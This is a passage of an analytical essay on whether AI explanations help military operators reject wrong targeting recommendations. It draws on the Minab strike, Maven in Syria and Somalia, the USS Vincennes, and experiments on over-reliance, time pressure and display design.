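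It is still unsettled whether AI contributed to the strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed target lists that people had compiled over decades. They said that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, and that the base was a fixed one. By October, Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Bloomberg found that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg relied on officials involved in an internal review that the Pentagon had still not published in late October.

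Both accounts can be true. If Maven took the site from the old database, people made the original mistake and the software repeated it. A commander might then have seen a database entry and a Maven recommendation that seemed to support each other, even though the recommendation was based on the entry.

In that case, an accurate explanation of Maven's reasoning, such as "Listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility", would not have exposed the error. A recent image next to the old one, or the analyst's note, would have given a commander grounds to refuse. More time to look at the existing record would not have helped much. Albergotti's sources describe a standard human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) released a letter to the Pentagon complaining that reviewers kept revalidating the target for years after the analyst's warning.

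Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that since the strike Palantir has changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command has also tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence. These changes could remove many wrong recommendations before anyone sees them, if the software has access to newer evidence and doesn't only reread the same database. They do not make commanders better at spotting the errors that remain, and people tend to check an aid less when it is highly accurate.

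### Maven's early years in Syria and Somalia

Maven's algorithms had been in use for years before Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 case in the Syrian village of Barisha, where American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching the surveillance feeds had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

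If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but its occupants were mistakenly treated as a threat. A heat map would have been brightest over the vehicle and a confidence figure would have been high, but neither would have helped the commander identify who was inside. There is no public information on what else the commander saw or how long the decision took.

Airwars also examined Somalia, where the military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased afterwards, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. This counts against any claim that Maven obviously made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that Maven made them more dangerous. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without them. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes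 in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Harm could have risen for that reason alone, or because the United States carried out more strikes. If 20 strikes kill 10 civilians in one period and 40 strikes kill 20 in the next, total harm has doubled but the average strike is no more deadly.

The comparison is even less informative about explanations, because Shabibi describes algorithms that detect objects in drone footage, not a change in the reasons shown to operators.

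### Correct data aboard the USS Vincennes

People can also go wrong by disregarding a system that is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output in favor of their own judgment.

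The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower version. Recordings from the ship's Aegis system showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them and sending a code associated with Iranian military aircraft. They misread or misreported accurate data, rather than rejecting a recommendation to hold fire. It is also doubtful that this was algorithm aversion, which would mean that they discounted the data because a machine had supplied it. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and a crew that expected an air attack might have misheard a human lookout just as badly.

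The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. An upward arrow would have saved them this work. As with the delayed map of friendly positions, people under fire needed the display to do the calculation, so designers should be wary of relying on source data alone.

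### What official texts ask for

Under the US-led political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to use it with judgment and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A provisional May 2025 text from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. Kahn and colleagues quote both passages.

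Neither passage requires testing explanations on operators. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing of military AI, but in general terms that a state could satisfy by measuring the software's accuracy. A state could meet the training provision with a course on the system's limitations, without checking whether operators who take it reject more wrong targets. The UN group's wording comes closer to requiring a test on operators, because detecting automation bias seems to require measuring how people respond when the aid is wrong. However, it does not specify a method, and a questionnaire about trust might be accepted.

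The Pentagon's principles require AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. But CNN, reporting on the Chinese ship, found that American organizations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Two days before that story appeared, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

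### What the field evidence can settle

These episodes cannot show whether explanations make operators more or less likely to approve a wrong target. Finding out would require comparing displays, as the Israeli researchers attempted with their replica system, and counting the wrong recommendations that people refused. The public record contains almost no refusals, and the approvals it contains are a poor sample. The error at Minab became known because the building was a school with a website, so reporters could establish what it was. A mistaken strike on an ordinary house, chosen from phone records, may leave reporters with nothing to check the target against.

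The cases are better evidence about where errors come from. At Minab the fault was in an old record, and at Barisha it was probably in what people inferred from a correct detection. Displaying the software's reasoning, however clearly, would not have corrected either fault. The false report about the ship is different because the software itself misread the intelligence, and tracing its conclusion back to the sources was enough to expose the error.

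## Why explanations help in some tasks and not in others

In experiments, a reason as short as "dense fog" helped students refuse unnecessary detours for a convoy, while heat maps and written arguments have seldom helped people refuse wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support. That must be right, but designers need to know which differences matter. The main candidates are whether the explanation lets the operator check the answer, how much effort checking takes, how much time is available, and how much the operator already trusted the aid.

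### Whether the operator can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If software reports only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the software also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

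Like the drawn route, the fuel figures in the vehicle task can be compared with the map, so an operator can see whether the aid has allowed for the traffic ahead. A heat map over a blurred truck gives the operator nothing to compare, because the shape it highlights is still blurred.

Fok and Weld give two reasons why explaining an AI's reasoning rarely exposes its errors. An AI can reach a wrong answer for a credible reason, as when pipes look like a rail. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, such as the trees behind a real launcher, and an operator who notices the bad reason may then reject a valid target. Even an operator who avoids that mistake has to assess the image again from the start, so the explanation saves no work.

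On this view, whether an explanation accurately describes the software's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision. A sharp photograph of a launch rail helps the operator even if the software flagged the truck because of its wheel tracks. This conflicts with Sullivan's legal argument that a commander must know how the software weighed the information. An armed force can reconcile the two by auditing the weighing in advance and giving the operator the photograph.

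As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations in 24 of these did not allow verification, and none of the 24 clearly showed explanations helping people and AI together do better than either alone. In the other five, they judge that the explanations did allow verification, and people and AI together did better than either alone. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how each study had come out. They classed the written arguments for the law-school logic questions as uncheckable, though a careful reader can check an argument.

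The vehicle experiments are a harder test of the theory and only partly support it. Operators could check the graphs against the map, and the graphs improved discrimination. But students rejected barely more of the wrong advice with the graphs than without them, so people evidently don't always check an answer when they can.

### What a check costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against accepting it, which takes no effort. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task alone.

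They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the highlighted route always went through a wall.

In the smallest mazes, highlighting the route made no difference to over-reliance, since people could easily find the way themselves. The result for the middle size was unclear. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route followed fewer wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues report a model estimate of 1.74 for this effect. If that is in log-odds, as seems likely from the other estimates, someone who would otherwise follow half of the wrong answers would follow about 15 per cent of them, with a plausible range of 6 to 29 per cent.

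The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, left, up", which a patient person could trace with a finger. People over-relied more with the directions than with the highlights, and about as much as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

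An explanation that people can check may still fail to help if checking it is tedious, as happened with the written directions. This may also be why the vehicle graphs helped people spot errors less than the convoy's short reasons did.

The maze experiment was favorable to explanations in one respect, because every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route, whereas a heat map can look the same for a right label and a wrong one. The experiment shows how well people use explanations that expose errors, but an armed force also needs to know how often its own aid's explanations expose them.

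Suppose an operator has an hour to review 60 recommended targets, 12 of which are wrong. Approving a target unchecked takes 5 seconds, and checking it properly means watching ten minutes of drone video. The operator checks as many randomly chosen targets as the hour allows and approves the rest unchecked.

| Display | Seconds per unchecked target | Seconds per checked target | Targets checked | Errors caught, on average |
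|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 5 | 600 | 5 | 1 |
| Written reasons, read every time | 25 | 620 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| Link to a short clip of the truck bed | – | 30 | 60 | Up to 12 |

The written reasons take 20 seconds to read, and the operator still has to watch the video, so the operator checks fewer targets than with no explanation. With the clip, the operator can check every target in half the available time, but will catch all 12 errors only if the clip is clear enough to distinguish a rail from pipes and the software hasn't picked the one moment when the pipes looked most like a rail.

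Over-reliance also depends on what people gain by checking. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50, over-reliance fell. But in the mazes, the person who failed to check lost the money, whereas in targeting, a wrong approval mainly harms the people in the house. An operator whose superiors count approvals per shift may even gain by not checking. If over-reliance is partly a choice, commanders can influence it without changing the display.

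### Ten seconds per slide

A deadline should make people rely on an aid more, since it leaves less time for their own work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

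The researchers calculated the weight each expert gave the AI's advice by measuring how far their estimate moved towards the AI's figure, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). At these averages, an expert whose own estimate was 20 per cent and who saw an AI estimate of 40 per cent would answer 29.6 per cent without the countdown and 30.8 per cent with it.

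Even this small shift may be partly an artefact. The measure counts any change between the two sessions, including a change away from the AI's figure. People who estimate in a hurry are probably less consistent from one session to the next, which would raise the apparent weight on advice even if they ignored it. In a second analysis, which accounts for direction, the weight on the AI's advice was also higher under the countdown (0.48 against 0.41), but Rosbach and colleagues report no test of that difference.

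Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 7 per cent of all assessments, both with and without the countdown. These mistakes were an average of 28 percentage points from the truth under time pressure and 19 without it. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

Relying more on the AI was also reasonable, because hurrying made the experts' unaided estimates worse. The AI reduced their average error by about 3 points when they were hurried and 2 when they were not. A tired reviewer with a long queue is in the same position. With less time for each target, it makes more sense to trust a good aid, but the reviewer is also less likely to notice when it is wrong. A reviewer who must accept or reject a recommendation can't choose a figure between their own and the AI's, so giving the aid more weight would lead them to approve more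 of the close cases. If an aid makes 100 wrong recommendations a day, a rise of 3 percentage points in the share of these that reviewers accept means three more wrong approvals a day.

Explanations may not offset the effects of time pressure. The AI's display marked the cells it had detected and showed example images in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether hurried experts would have done better or worse without the marks and examples. In the vehicle task, showing the aid's reasoning did not make up for a shorter deadline. A queue differs from a countdown, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, because a reviewer can hurry through the easy cases to save time for the hard ones, although this works only if the reviewer can tell which cases are hard.

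### Operators who trust too little or too much

Some explanations only make people more willing to accept advice. Whether this does harm depends on how willing they already were. The table shows two invented operators who are equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (d′ = 1.5). One distrusts the aid and the other defers to it. Each then gets a persuasive explanation that lowers the cut-off for acceptance, c, by 0.5 and leaves d′ unchanged.

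| Operator | Right ones approved (of 80) | Wrong ones approved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful, no explanation | 40 | 1 |
| Distrustful, persuasive explanation | 55 | 3 |
| Deferential, no explanation | 75 | 10 |
| Deferential, persuasive explanation | 78 | 14 |

The distrustful operator approves 15 more valid targets and 2 more wrong ones. The deferential operator was already approving nearly all the valid targets, so about half of that operator's additional approvals are mistakes. The reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel could likewise help or hurt, depending on how many wrong recommendations they were already approving.

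In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried changing the explanation to suit the person's trust in the AI. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned which answers were right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its wrong diagnoses 26 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 8 per cent of the time if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

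In one version, people saw reasons the AI might be right when their trust fell below 5. They rejected less of its good advice, and their accuracy rose by 10 to 19 per cent. In another version, people saw reasons the AI might be wrong when their trust rose above 8. They accepted less of its bad advice, and their accuracy rose by 8 to 20 per cent. Always showing supporting reasons helped less, and it made the doctors less accurate.

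These percentages cover only the moments when trust was low or high, and the explanations may have affected which people reached those moments. The gains across all disagreements were smaller. When people saw a supporting explanation, they also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the pause may have helped. A 10-second pause with no added reasons reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" had little effect, which suggests that the reasons themselves mattered in that case.

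An armed force would have trouble copying the method. Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a trust rating after every problem, and their attempts to infer trust from behaviour were too inaccurate to replace the ratings. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which gave them a basis for adjusting their trust. The researchers also counted the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Software that presents a stronger case for a strike whenever an officer becomes doubtful would be hard to defend, even if it improved average accuracy. Showing reasons for doubt to an officer who has become too trusting carries much less risk.

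### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people skip checks because accepting a recommendation is easier, a display can make accepting it harder. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such designs to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or required pauses to interrupt hasty judgments.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that kept people from seeing an AI's answer immediately. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The AI, which explained its answers, identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In one design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's. In another they waited 30 seconds for its answer, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The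 researchers pooled the three designs and compared them with displays that showed the AI's answer and explanation immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Answer and explanation at once | The three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Over-reliance fell by a quarter, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost some of the benefit of good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time with the forcing designs and 72 per cent without them. On these figures, d′, which measures how well people told good advice from bad, was about 0.5 with the forcing designs and 0.2 without them, and the designs made people less inclined to agree with the AI. In targeting, where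 wrongly approving a target is usually worse than missing one, this would be a good trade-off.

When the AI was wrong, people using designs meant to reduce over-reliance still did far worse than people who had no AI. They also found these designs more complex, and tended to give the worst ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average. A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 recommendations would take operators more than eight hours.

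The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the fall from 64 to 48 per cent does not measure the effect of deciding first. Other experiments suggest that deciding first gives limited protection. The students with Holbrook's robot had all committed to an answer before it contradicted them, and so had the people using the chat assistant for drone alerts, who gave up most of their correct answers. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people made meal-planning decisions for diabetes on their own before they saw an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 46 per cent of their correct answers. Neither adding questions to make them reflect nor asking for their own input significantly improved accuracy, though with 18 people per design the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

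Kahn and colleagues tried deciding first with the West Point cadets, who classified each aircraft before any recommendation appeared and gave up few correct answers. But the experiment compared advice after the first answer only with no advice, not with advice before it, so the order may have had nothing to do with the cadets' caution. Deciding first would also be harder in practice because an analyst, unlike a cadet classifying an aircraft, may have no opinion about a house until the software has put it on a list.

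### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

A more drastic design gives the operator evidence on both sides but no conclusion. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this design on 375 people in Germany, who estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group had no help. Three others saw the AI's estimate, the evidence for and against a high income, or both. A fifth group had to click to see each side's evidence.

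The score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. People who saw only the AI's estimate averaged 0.173, those who saw only the evidence 0.185, and those with no help 0.200. People who had to click to see the evidence did worst, at 0.230. None of these differences was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with four decisions per person. The evidence slowed people down, from about 41 seconds per decision to between 52 and 57. Only 63 per cent of the people who had to click looked at both sides every time.

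Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and others that found the opposite. Evidence without a recommendation improved people's judgments of house prices and took no extra time. The software showed some evidence by default, which may have helped.

The "evidence" in the income study consisted of factor weights, such as how much a university degree raised the model's estimate. People could not check whether the degree deserved that weight, so by Fok and Weld's standard the display was unlikely to help. A targeting display could list facts an operator can check, such as a raised rail that supports the software's conclusion and a building site next door that counts against it. The operator would then at least see more than the evidence in the conclusion's favor.

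Leaving out the recommendation is difficult because when software picks one truck out of thousands and shows it to an analyst, the analyst will take that as a recommendation, whatever the display leaves out. The students in the vehicle study also chose less accurately when the researchers removed the recommendation. Neither the income study nor the vehicle study used military operators.

### Sources in place of reasons

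Giving operators the underlying documents or images seems the most promising design, because it meets Fok and Weld's condition directly. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display on 208 people checking factual claims. For each of eight claims, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and its level of certainty, and people could open the two documents it had used without leaving the page. A third of the participants saw only this, while the others also saw written reasons for either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. All participants could use the verdict or ask for more research.

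| Written reasons | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| For the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| For the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Discrimination (d′) is about 1.0 in every row, so the written reasons did not improve people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. They did lead people to open fewer documents, as the cost account predicts, because reading a summary takes less effort than reading the source. This did no measurable harm here, but in an intelligence cell the unopened document may be the one showing that the house has new tenants.

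Everyone in the study had the documents, so it can't show how much the documents helped. That requires experiments comparing people with and without sources. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes one in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while over-reliance was lower when sources were cited. According to Warren and colleagues, people in that experiment clicked on the sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, and the researchers had chosen sources that were correct. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared retrieved passages and written explanations as aids for checking an AI's answers about a document. Both made checking faster than using the document alone, with no loss of accuracy overall. But people relied on the AI less when they saw the passages and more when they saw the explanations,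 and the extra reliance seems to have been associated with missing more of the AI's errors.

Where the evidence appears also affects how often people check it. Almost everyone in the fact-checking study opened at least one document, probably because the documents were on the same page. Analysts are likely to make far fewer checks if they have to go to another system for the original video.

Sources also have to be accurate, and the operator has to be able to judge them. Warren and colleagues left out the publishers' names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess where the documents came from and took statistics as a sign of quality. At Minab the source was itself the outdated record, so someone would have had to decide in advance to include a recent satellite image in the display as well.

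The Israeli personnel did see source data, but its effect on how many wrong recommendations they rejected is unknown. The fact-checkers were members of the public who had up to five minutes for each claim, far longer than the approval times reported from Gaza.
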